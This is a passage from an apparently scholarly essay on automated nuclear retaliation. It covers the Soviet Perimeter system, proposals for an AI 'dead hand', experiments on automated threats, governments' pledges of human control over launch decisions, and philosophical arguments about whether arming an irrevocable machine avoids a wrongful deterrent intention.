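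The comparison with punishment works better for the leaders who order an attack, because they can heed a warning and do wrong if they ignore it. But a machine that punished only those leaders would have to find them and spare everyone nearby, and nuclear weapons are poorly suited to that.

### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Perimeter was much less destructive than Kahn's machine because it would launch ordinary missiles.

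The Soviet leadership had some reason to doubt its own resolve. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), leaders at a 1972 exercise heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general present recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button, and that he asked his defense minister whether this was definitely an exercise. By the early 1980s, Soviet planners also feared that American missiles in Europe might kill the leadership before it could give an order.

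Smith, in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, describes a network of sensors, communication links and hardened bunkers with a computer at its center. The sensors looked for the effects of nuclear explosions. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, lists shaking of the ground, flashes of light and sudden increases in air pressure. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed a former Soviet officer named Valery Yarynich for *Wired* in 2009, reported that the system went through its checks in this order:

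1. Had a senior official switched it on? It was normally dormant, and officials were to activate it only in a crisis.
2. Did the sensors indicate that nuclear weapons had hit Soviet territory?
3. Were there still working communication links to the General Staff? If so, and if no further signs of attack appeared for a period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system would shut down, on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders.
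4. If the links were dead, the system gave the authority to launch to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.

According to Beudot, three officers were on duty. If they decided to launch, they would fire command missiles, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Those missiles would launch without any action by their silo crews, who might already be dead. The Soviets tested the system on November 13, 1984. Smith (2009) writes in *The Dead Hand* that a missile took off from Kapustin Yar, east of Stalingrad, and about forty minutes later a large intercontinental missile launched from its silo in Kazakhstan.

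On this account, Perimeter automated the detection of an attack and the transmission of the order, but not the decision. Unlike Alexander's satellite, it would not retaliate unless the officers acted. Their position would have been much like that of the survivors of Kavka's nation N, but with even less information. They would have known there had been explosions and Moscow was silent, but perhaps not who had attacked or whether anyone was still negotiating. Perimeter also reduced the number of people who had to be willing to retaliate, from crews all over the country to a few officers in a bunker.

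Writers disagree about how automatic the system was. A Daily Kos (2009) account says the Soviets drew up plans for a version without the officers, called Dead Hand, but dropped it because they thought it too risky to trust computers with the decision. A RAND paper on accidental nuclear war describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or orders from the national leadership, and lists a false alarm from it as one of three ways such a war could start. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, since officers in a bunker could also launch without the national leadership. Part of the confusion is that Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, used "Dead Hand" for one of two ways of triggering the command missiles, while others use it for the whole system. Beudot also writes as if Perimeter was always watching for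 an attack, whereas Yarynich said that someone had to switch it on first. The account with the officers is more detailed, but it is not beyond doubt, because much of the evidence comes from former officials' memories.

The Soviets kept Perimeter secret until their country collapsed. Western satellites watched the 1984 test, but Smith says it seemed unexceptional and was soon forgotten. The secrecy greatly weakened the system as a deterrent. Suppose American planners had believed that destroying Moscow would leave a 40 percent chance of retaliation, unaware that Perimeter had raised the chance from 40 to 90 percent. The system would not have made them less likely to attack, but it would have made an attack more than twice as likely to lead to a second massacre. Perimeter also failed Alexander's notice condition, because even the American leaders, who most needed the warning, did not get it.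 The speaker quoted by Daily Kos thinks that concealing the system was a dangerous mistake. People who have since called for an American equivalent have at least done so in public.

Yarynich gave Thompson a different explanation, that Perimeter was meant partly to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. If radar showed what might be incoming missiles, a leader without Perimeter had a few minutes to fire before he lost the chance. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait to find out whether the alarm was real, knowing that retaliation was possible even if he died. The Americans did not need to know about the system for this to work. But a leader had reason to wait only if he trusted the officers in the bunker to launch.

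## Proposals to automate nuclear retaliation with AI, 2019 to 2026

According to the most detailed account, Perimeter still left the decision to launch to officers in a bunker. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught nuclear strategy to the US Air Force, suggested going further. They thought the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence." Their article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, appeared on the website War on the Rocks, and Air University, the Air Force's university, also carried it.

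### Six minutes to decide

Their main worry was how little time the United States would have to respond to an attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the country. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile about 15. A RAND engineer they quote thinks a hypersonic cruise missile could arrive six minutes after launch. Russia was also developing weapons that are hard to detect, such as stealthy cruise missiles that fly low and take roundabout routes. An enemy might use these first, to destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation.

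Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick the approved response that fitted it and order the launch. Lowther and McGiffin say this would be far more than a "dead man" switch like Perimeter, because the system would assess the attack itself. It would presumably also have to launch while the enemy's missiles were still in the air, whereas Perimeter waited for explosions on Soviet soil. A system that launched by mistake would be starting the war rather than retaliating. The American bishops feared this in 1983 when they warned against automatic launch on warning.

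Lowther and McGiffin considered three other ways out:

- The United States could put its land-based missiles on trucks and trains, so that enough of them would survive a surprise attack for it to decide afterward. It would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders, and rewrite a modernization plan that was already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.
- It could watch for signs that an enemy was preparing to attack, and strike first. They call this "antithetical to American values" but perhaps better than the destruction of American society.
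- It could base missiles near its enemies' borders, so that they had as little time as it did, and hope that the shared danger would lead to arms control. They think this is how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came about. If even one nuclear power refused to take part, the plan would fail.

AI was the fourth option, and they were less sure of it than their title suggests. They admitted that its failures were numerous. A computer had learned the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but they acknowledged that no system could learn nuclear war that way. They expected AI to ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree." They ended by saying that their primary concern was that the country's current plans ignored the problem, rather than which option it chose.

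They wrote little about morality. They saw an ethical difficulty in absorbing a first strike, because so many Americans would die, and they complained that Russia and China did not share the moral dilemmas "that keep Americans awake at night." They did not discuss the people the automatic response would kill. They treated the machine purely as a way to make retaliation certain, and did not suggest, as Alexander had about punishment, that it might relieve anyone of guilt.

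### Whether the United States needs one

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply on the same website, argues that warning times have not shrunk as much as they say. Russia's new Avangard glider is harder to track than an ordinary missile but slower over a long flight, so it would give a president more time to order retaliation. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but not the bomber and command bases in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched from submarines could surprise Washington, but they could have done so for decades.

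O'Brien also points out that some American missile submarines are always at sea, which seems to me the strongest objection to the proposal. An enemy who destroyed every silo and killed the president would still face those submarines, and a successor could order them to fire hours or days later. The decision has to be made within minutes only if the aim is to launch weapons before they are destroyed. There might still be nobody left to decide, but O'Brien lists cheaper remedies for that, all of which keep the decision with a person. The government could disperse leaders among mobile command posts, restore midair refueling to the president's plane, or give submarine captains sealed letters, as Britain does.

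O'Brien questioned whether the system was feasible because a computer in a nuclear war could not be sure that anything it detected was real. Before a war, the enemy would have every reason to feed American sensors false data. Once fighting started, it would attack the satellites and communication links on which the system depends. A computer playing Go does not face this problem, because the pieces are always where they appear to be. O'Brien doubted that a computer would handle the uncertainty of war better than people do, and thought it might do far worse.

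AI has improved so much since 2019 that his doubts about how computers handle ambiguous evidence carry less weight. But even a more intelligent system cannot recover the data a destroyed satellite would have sent. It might correctly judge that it had too little information, so somebody would have to decide beforehand whether it should fire when in doubt. A system that fires when in doubt will sometimes kill millions of people by mistake, while one that holds fire lets an enemy hope to escape retaliation by destroying its sensors.

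O'Brien's last objection is moral. He quotes a statement in a 1970s IBM training document that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. But the people behind the machine could be held accountable, as Walzer argued, so O'Brien's point works better as a reason not to build the device than as a claim about who would be to blame afterward.

### Warning, advice and launch

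O'Brien saw a role for computers in nuclear strategy. He recalls that in 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later of the same ship unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the pictures only in January 1963, after the crisis was over. Software that had connected them in time would have warned Kennedy's advisers, some of whom were planning to invade, that there were probably nuclear warheads on the island. This use of computers is very different from the one Lowther and McGiffin described.

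AI could help detect an attack, advise a leader on how to respond, or order the response itself. Governments are openly pursuing its use in detection. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine data from satellites, radar and other sources to spot threats that analysts might miss. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Human operators still interpret the warnings.

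The use of AI for advice is harder to see from outside. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast conversation with two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi suggests that AI could help a president during a nuclear war by identifying targets that other weapons had already destroyed or that no longer mattered to his aims. Chris McGuire, the other official, thinks it is "profoundly wrong" to want AI kept out of the nuclear command system altogether. He would bar it only from deciding to use the weapons.

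No state is known to be building an AI system that would decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, knew of no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for deciding to launch. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* reported that AI was being integrated into nuclear systems and that safeguards were lagging behind. Those systems include sensors and communications, so the report doesn't imply that any state has automated the launch decision. Russia is the closest to an exception. Lowther and McGiffin quote Viktor Yesin, a former commander of its missile forces, as saying that Perimeter still works and has been improved, but the quote doesn't establish whether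 officers still make the final decision.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan considers automatic launch the easier danger to forbid. In a Washington speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he said the worst risks might come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true." A president may have complete authority over the launch but still rely on information assembled by software, perhaps in an ordinary intelligence system that nobody thinks of as nuclear. If the software reports an attack with high confidence and the president has six minutes to decide, his consent may add little, though it would still matter morally because he could refuse.

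### An automated threat over Estonia

Kahn and Schelling reasoned that an enemy would more readily believe in retaliation that nobody could stop. The American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested a version of this idea. Their paper *Out of the Loop* (2025) compares a leader who gives the launch decision to a computer with a driver who wins a game of chicken by throwing his steering wheel out of the car. The ruinous consequences of carrying out the threat will not deter a computer unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.

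Participants in Britain were asked to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it. They then read a second scenario, in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. This scenario had two versions. In the human version, Putin would give the order to fire. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems would launch by themselves if its sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had ordered the arrangement, and in the automated version they also confirmed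 that the system was switched on.

In the two public studies, each person read only one of these versions. The second study, meant as a harder test, left out a sentence telling participants that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The members of parliament were too few to divide into groups, so each read both versions in random order. The table shows what automation added to an explicit nuclear threat.

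| | First public study | Second public study | Members of parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Did support for crossing the line fall? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
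| Did an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the human version. Members of parliament put the chance that Russia would fire at an average of 39.1 percent with automation and 38.5 percent without it. Automation still made them less willing to defend Estonia in the way Putin had forbidden. Nine points in a group of 117 is only ten or eleven people, so this result needs to be repeated before anyone relies heavily on it.

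It is not obvious why automation made the politicians more cautious if they thought Russia was no more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less certain of their estimates, since the technology was new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for giving in to an unprecedented threat. On either explanation, automation made the threat more effective without making it more believable, which is not how Kahn or Schelling expected such a device to work.

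Participants in the experiments knew for certain that the automated system existed and was running. Proving this to an enemy is one of the hardest parts of making an automated threat, and Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that a real government would struggle to do it. The government would not want to show its enemies the source code, and everyone would know it had a reason to lie. Leaders are also reluctant to give up power over such decisions, so an enemy may suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz still think an enemy might believe the claim if it came from a desperate government or one known to distrust its own army.

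A more important limit is that Putin's threat was aggressive. He was trying to keep a conquest rather than deter a nuclear attack on Russia, and NATO could set off the machine by using conventional weapons to help an ally. The results are therefore weak evidence about automatic retaliation of the kind that Lowther and McGiffin had in mind. An enemy already has good reason to expect a reply to a nuclear attack on American cities. Suppose he puts the chance at 95 percent with a president in charge and 99 percent with a machine. By the reasoning used earlier for Berlin, the machine would make the difference only if he valued what he could gain at between 95 and 99 percent of the harm he would suffer from retaliation. Few enemies are likely to fall in that range. Automation could add more to an aggressive threat, which is much harder to believe when a person has to carry it out.

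This makes it harder to justify automation by its effect on credibility. Kavka defended the intention to retaliate only for someone trying to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense. In this scenario, the offense is the invasion, and the automated threat protects the invader. If automated threats work, they also work for conquerors, perhaps better than for states that only want to avoid attack. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend them to anyone. They found that explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, also made the British public more afraid of Russia and more willing to pay for defense, so the government making the threat might come to regret it.

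### What governments have promised

Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in control. McGuire recalls that when he suggested such a promise at the White House in 2021, Department of Defense officials found the idea "weird." But the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. That year, the United States, Britain and France made a similar promise in a paper for the United Nations that did not mention AI. The American report of May 2026 repeated the commitment.

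On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* described this as the first time the two countries had agreed on this point. Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's National Security Council, would not call it an agreement. The two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. He still considered that a success in dealing with China on nuclear policy.

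The system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would break the American promise of 2022, because a computer would both assess the attack and order the reply. It is less clear whether it would break the understanding with China, since neither government specified when the human must decide. A president who had approved each response in advance could say that a human had made the decision. McGuire's view also leaves room for automatic retaliation, which would operate once nuclear weapons were already in flight. He insists that a person must make the first decision to use them, but says that once they are flying "either way, all bets are off," and he expects officials to delegate decisions from then on, possibly even to AI.

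American law adds fairly little. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House introduced a bill to deny federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. The defense authorization act of December 2024 contains a milder statement of policy, which is much easier to set aside than a ban on spending. Under this policy, the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy is closer to the promise of 2022 than to the understanding with China, because it covers carrying out the decision as well as making it.

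The UN General Assembly first took up the subject in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution adopted on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urged nuclear states to publish doctrines stating that AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. According to Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, every nuclear state voted against this one or abstained.

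The United States was one of the nine states that voted no. It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation feared that the broader text would lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The vote is therefore weak evidence that Washington wants to automate its deterrent. It suggests that the nuclear states would rather make their own promises, which they can word and withdraw as they like. Schwartz and Horowitz list such promises from the United States, China, Britain and France, but not from Russia, which inherited Perimeter.

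Schwartz and Horowitz would prefer a binding treaty against automated launch, written into each country's own law. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell what a computer is authorized to do. But they argue that a state caught breaking a public commitment would face worse consequences than one that had never made it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into practical safeguards.

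The latest promises are still only general principles. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. On Bessent's account, the understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons but may require less, because a president who chose the targets and switched on an automatic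 system during a crisis would have been involved.

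## Whether arming a machine avoids the wrongful intention

The standard argument condemns nuclear deterrence because it requires someone to intend to do wrong. But a president who switches on an automatic retaliation system may never have to decide to retaliate. Whether anyone has the wrongful intention then depends on what people would still have to do after an attack, and on whether someone can intend a massacre that nobody will order.

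### Four arrangements

Suppose that a state is in what Kavka called a special deterrent situation, so that only a sincere threat is likely to work and carrying it out would be wrong. It could leave its retaliation to:

- a leader, who will decide after an attack;
- a machine that detects the attack and prepares the launch, but fires only if a person confirms;
- a recallable machine, which fires by itself unless someone stops it;
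- an irrevocable machine, which nobody can stop once an attack has set it off.

The table applies the same tests to each.

| Arrangement | The missiles fly if | After an attack, someone must be willing to | Could a good and rational leader sincerely make the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader decides | The leader gives the order and the crews obey | Order the launch, or obey | No |
| Human confirmation | Someone confirms | Confirm the launch | No |
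| Recallable machine | Nobody stops it | Leave the switch alone | Only so far as the attack might kill everyone able to stop it |
| Irrevocable machine | The machine works | Do nothing further | Yes, if it was right to arm the machine |

Human confirmation makes little difference to the intention, because confirming a launch is a way of ordering it. But it may move the intention to somebody else, as Perimeter did by giving authority to officers in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority in some circumstances. If a president delegates to a general, the general has to be willing to order a massacre, even though the president may never have to order one.

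### The case for escape

Kavka came close to defending the irrevocable machine in a 1987 reply to Douglas Lackey. Lackey had argued that if it is wrong to do something when a certain condition arises, it is also wrong to build a device that will force you to do it then, provided there is a real chance the condition will arise. Lackey thought forming a deterrent intention had the same moral status as setting up such a device, so it was also wrong.

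Kavka allows that the two might be equivalent, but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the device has no intentions, and that the person who sets it up intends to prevent an attack. At most, that person also intends to risk starting a physical process that may end in the killing, and this is wrong only if the risk is unjustified. Dworkin, who opposes deterrence, agrees that Lackey's argument begs the question, because someone who already accepts a certain risk of retaliating can consistently accept a machine that sets the risk at that level.

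If this description is right, the third step of the standard argument fails, because the leader will never have to give an order to retaliate and so does not need to intend to give one.

The machine also weakens the second paradox, though Kavka did not say so. A good leader could not intend to retaliate because he knew he would have conclusive reasons not to when the time came. But he can press a switch today for the reasons he has today, which include preventing the attack. Gauthier's couch, with its tube to deliver the toxin, works the same way. You can accept the tube tonight without expecting any reason to drink in the morning, because by then you will have no choice. Kavka allowed for this solution when he wrote that the leader would have to make himself worse unless he could "substantially alter the basic facts of the situation," as an irrevocable machine does.

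With a machine, nobody would have to corrupt himself to become willing to retaliate, either. A leader could keep his judgment intact and would be less likely to start a war than one who had been hardened to retaliate, although the machine may have dangers of its own.

An irrevocable machine would also replace the crews who had to be ready to fire. Kroon describes a critique of deterrence which holds that the people who implement it must be immoral, irrational or both. The machine would still need technicians, and they would know what it was for, but nobody would ever ask them to fire. Kenny condemned the willingness to massacre in servicemen, and a country that no longer needed that willingness would be better in that respect, whatever one thinks of its leader.

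### When the killing happens

The most serious objection is that a leader who arms the machine has no later act to intend only because he has already done the act. Finkelstein and Katz compare deterrent threats with a puzzle that German criminal lawyers call *actio libera in causa*, in which someone arranges to commit a crime while he is not responsible for his actions. For example, a man has himself hypnotized so that he will murder his wife in a trance. The traditional solution is to hold him liable for what he did while he was still fully responsible, and to treat what he did in the trance like the flight of a bullet he had already fired. They also mention a man who poisons his wife's tea. Poisoning the tea was a killing, even though she drank it later and died later still.

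This reasoning does not work for every crime. Finkelstein and Katz imagine a burglar who has himself shot from a cannon through a jeweler's window. Arranging the shot causes him to enter the building later, but arranging it is not entering. But a person can kill simply by causing a death. So if the attack comes and the machine works, the leader will have massacred people by arming it, perhaps years earlier. Wu (2026), in *When Decapitation No Longer Matters*, similarly treats the decision as made when people design and authorize an automatic system, before any crisis begins.

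The leader might reply that the enemy's decision to attack comes between his act and the deaths. But he set the machine to respond to that decision, just as the owner of a spring gun sets it to fire when a burglar opens the door, and the burglar's decision does not excuse the owner. Most of the people the machine would kill also had no part in the enemy's decision.

Making the killing conditional does not help either. The Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal statutes, treats a conditional purpose as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. Finkelstein and Katz cite this rule when they ask whether a sincere threat to shoot could amount to attempted murder. They doubt that it could when the threat is very unlikely to end in a shooting. Still, the exception would not cover a machine aimed at cities, because an attack by a child's government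 does not make the child's death less of a harm.

The objection becomes stronger if we ask why people believe the wrongful intentions principle in the first place. Kavka gave three reasons, and they apply to arming a machine about as well as to forming an intention:

- We think a would-be murderer just as bad if his victim happens to die first. A leader whose machine never fires may owe his clean record to the enemy in much the same way, although he at least armed it to bring about that result.
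- We think someone who changes his mind has corrected a fault. The leader has made sure that after an attack he cannot correct it.
- We often treat an intention as the beginning of the act. Arming the machine is the beginning of the act quite literally.

It would be odd to find these reasons convincing and still think that a leader could avoid the principle by acting early. If, as Dworkin says, the machine differs from ordinary deterrence only in ruling out second thoughts, the leader has still formed the wrongful intention and has made it permanent.

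Giving up a choice is not wrong in general, and people do it whenever they sign a contract. But a leader who arms the machine gives up the last chance to prevent a massacre, and in a special deterrent situation he knows that he ought to take that chance.

### The deaths or the fear of them

The leader might accept that he would be killing people and still deny that he intends anyone's death. The enemy's belief that the machine will fire is what protects his country. If the machine's missiles turned out to be duds, he would be relieved, as long as the enemy never found out. The deaths cannot be his means of keeping the peace, since they would occur only after the peace had ended. He could therefore say that he intends the fear and merely foresees that people might die, which the doctrine of double effect sometimes permits.

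But the machine's builder produces the fear by making it justified. He aims the machine at cities so that the people in them will die if an attack comes. He may hope that no attack ever comes, but he built the machine to make those deaths follow from an attack, so that connection is not a side effect of his plan.

Dworkin tests cases like this with two imaginary devices that can each deflect half of all incoming missiles. The "autoretaliator," which he borrows from Kavka, sends them to targets its owner chose in advance, in this case enemy cities. The "bounce-back" device can only return missiles to where they came from. If the enemy keeps its missiles near cities, the two devices might kill the same number of civilians.

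Suppose the enemy then disperses its population. The owner of the autoretaliator has to find the people again, because his threat depends on their being in danger. If the enemy instead moves its missile bases far from the cities, the owner of the bounce-back device does not have to change anything. Dworkin concludes that the bounce-back device is permissible and the autoretaliator is not, even though neither owner wants anyone to die.

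Dworkin did not apply this test to the retaliation machine, but a machine aimed at cities clearly fails it. Its engineers would have to revise the target list as people moved and find a way through any new missile defense. So even if the leader doesn't intend the deaths, he intends innocent people to be in mortal danger and uses that danger to control their government. Ramsey's babies are in the same position. Double effect does not allow a bad effect to be the means to a good one, and being held hostage is bad for people even if most of them seldom think about it.

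Kavka replied that the two owners may have different values without either acting wrongly. He compared using the autoretaliator to throwing a stick of dynamite out of a window just before it explodes. He thought this was permissible even though the explosion might injure people in the street. But the thrower would be just as safe if the street were empty. This makes him more like the owner of the bounce-back device, because the autoretaliator protects its owner only if there are people it could harm.

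Dworkin admits that his test commits him to allowing a device that bounced missiles onto Switzerland, whose people are no less innocent than the attacker's. He also asks, without answering, whether one may deflect a missile from a city of 80,000 people back to a city of 8 million. A device can pass the test and still be impermissible, because it can cause far too much harm even if no one intends any.

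### The recall switch

A recall switch lets someone stop an automatic deterrent if the alarm is false or retaliation would be pointless. This seems more humane, but it can weaken the threat. Retaliation is always wrong in a special deterrent situation, so a good leader who survived the attack would always use the switch, and an enemy who knew this would fear the machine much less. To restore the threat, the leader would have to intend to leave the switch alone, and so to let a massacre happen when he could easily prevent it.

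Someone who armed the missiles himself has a weak defense if he argues that letting the missiles launch is not as bad as launching them. Even if the castle owner in *The Doomsday Machine* may leave a forewarned trespasser to his crocodiles, a leader whose machine is about to destroy a city has a clear duty to stop it.

The switch does not ruin the threat completely, because the attack may kill everyone who could use it. Let *d* be the chance of that, and let *r* be the chance that a survivor who could use the switch would do so. The chance of retaliation is then

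*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*).

If *d* is 30 percent, the chance of retaliation is 30 percent when the leader would certainly use the switch if able, and 100 percent when he certainly would not. The first 30 percentage points require no wrongful intention about what to do after the attack, since the machine is in effect irrevocable for that portion and the leader can sincerely intend to stop it whenever he is able to. The other 70 depend entirely on his willingness to let it fire.

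An enemy who believed that the leader was good would therefore take care to leave him alive and within reach of the switch. The leader could give the switch to a vengeful officer, but the officer would then have the wrongful intention. He could also destroy the switch when a crisis began, but that would make the device irrevocable. Neither solution keeps both the full threat and the chance of mercy.

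### Leaving it on

The owners of an irrevocable machine may be able to disarm it in peacetime, even though nobody can stop it after an attack. Alexander's satellite is an example, because the authorities can still change which crimes it will punish in future, and how.

A leader who inherits such a machine cannot blame his predecessor for what it does. Each day that he could disarm it and does not, he decides to keep it armed, and his successors will face the same decision. None of these leaders, including the first, has to intend to retaliate later, but each shares responsibility for what happens while he could have switched the machine off.

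Each of them also needs his own justification. Suppose, as before, that each strike would kill 100 million people, and that arming the machine originally saved 9 million lives on average. Thirty years later the two countries are friendly. The chance of an attack is now 0.4 percent without the machine and 0.3 percent with it. Expected deaths are

without the machine: 0.004 × 100 million = 400,000;

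with the machine: 0.003 × 200 million = 600,000.

The machine still makes an attack less likely, but disarming it would now be better. A leader who left it on out of habit could not appeal to the emergency that had justified his predecessor.

The first leader could spare his successors this decision by building a machine that nobody could disarm. This would make his act harder to justify, because he would be deciding for them in circumstances he could not foresee, and sparing them the choice would hardly help those who wanted to turn the machine off.

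The state may also have an intention that none of its officials has. Kavka judged a state's intention by its weapons, its plans and what it would probably do. He imagined a society in which every citizen secretly opposes nuclear retaliation and intends to take no part in it, but wrongly believes that everyone else is in favor. If an attack came, enough citizens to carry out the retaliation would give in to what they thought the others expected. Kavka thought this society intends to retaliate, although none of its members does.

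He did not extend the example to machines, but an automatic deterrent passes his test more clearly than the secret opponents do. The capability and the plan are built into it, and nobody's reluctance can stop it. If it is wrong for a state to intend a massacre, replacing its officers with a machine does not avoid that wrong. Kavka left open whether the wrongful intentions principle applies to states.

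### The disarmed machine

A safer way to frighten the enemy with a machine is to build it, announce it and secretly leave it disarmed. This bluff would be better in one respect than that of McMahan's lone leader, because it needs no officers who are ready to fire. A few technicians would know the secret, but they would be guilty of nothing worse than lying. Dworkin thinks that lying about a deterrent is acceptable if bluffing is, and that what matters about a bluffing leader is that he is not prepared to injure innocent people.

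Whether a leader would choose a disarmed machine is also a good test of what he intends. If he wants only to make the enemy believe the threat, he should prefer a disarmed machine whenever it would work equally well. If he had that option and still armed the machine, he could hardly say that the deaths were no part of his plan.

The difficulty is getting the enemy to believe in it. An enemy may well doubt an announcement and ask to inspect the machine. An inspection good enough to prove that a real machine is armed would also expose a dummy, while one that a dummy could pass would leave some doubt about a real machine. Suppose that the enemy thinks a dummy and a real machine equally likely. Its inspectors always pass a real machine and catch four dummies out of five. If the machine passes, the chance that it is real rises from 50 percent to

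0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83 percent.

That might be enough to deter an attack, but a dummy has only one chance in five of getting that far. If it fails, the enemy knows that the threat was empty.

The leader might arm the machine for the inspection and quietly disarm it afterward. He would have a real doomsday device for a few days, with everything that is wrong with one, and a bluff after that. A cautious enemy would then demand permanent monitoring, which would prevent the leader from disarming the machine in secret.

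None of this helps in a special deterrent situation, where a bluff will probably fail. But such situations were supposed to be rare, and a dummy machine might make them rarer, because few people would have to keep the secret.

A dummy could also stay in place after everyone who knew it was fake had died. A later president might leave it on, believing it would destroy a dozen cities. He would be as willing to see a massacre as the owner of a real machine, though the dummy would put no one in danger of retaliation.

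### What each view allows

On a narrow reading, the wrongful intentions principle forbids people from intending to do something wrong themselves later. It rules out relying on a leader who intends to order retaliation or a person who intends to confirm the order. It also rules out a machine that can be recalled, to the extent that the threat depends on someone intending not to recall it. But it permits a machine that cannot be recalled, so a state could escape blame by destroying its recall switch, even though this would only make a massacre harder to stop. This is a very good reason not to rely on the narrow reading alone.

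A broader reading forbids a person to deliberately arrange, even conditionally, for something to happen that would be wrong for him to do himself. This condemns all four arrangements and permits only the dummy. It fits the views of Kenny and Grisez better, since both objected to the willingness to kill as well as to plans to give an order. It also agrees with Walzer's judgment that the people who programmed an automatic deterrent would be responsible for the second attack. The broader reading seems better because the reasons for condemning a conditional plan to kill do not depend on whether the killer has to act once or twice.

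Kavka would exempt deterrent intentions from the principle when their good effects are great enough. Dworkin says that, to be consistent, Kavka must also allow the machine, other things being equal. Kavka's premise about catastrophes permits a small risk of doing something inherently evil. If arming the machine becomes an act of massacre whenever deterrence fails, that risk equals the risk that deterrence will fail. On Kavka's view, the irrevocable machine may therefore be right, and a good person may be able to arm it without becoming worse. A milder form of the first paradox remains, because it can be right to build a device that will do what it would be wrong to do oneself.

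Gauthier's two positions have different implications for arming a machine, though he did not draw them. On his 1984 view, a rational leader could carry out the threat himself and would want a machine only to convince the enemy. On his 1994 view, the machine matters much more, because it would let a rational leader make an apocalyptic threat that he could not otherwise mean. Both conclusions are about rationality, so someone could accept either and still think it wicked to arm the machine.

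Lewis judged two acts separately, but an irrevocable machine leaves only the act of arming it. If that were the best way to protect the country, he could call it right without adding that a later act would be wrong.

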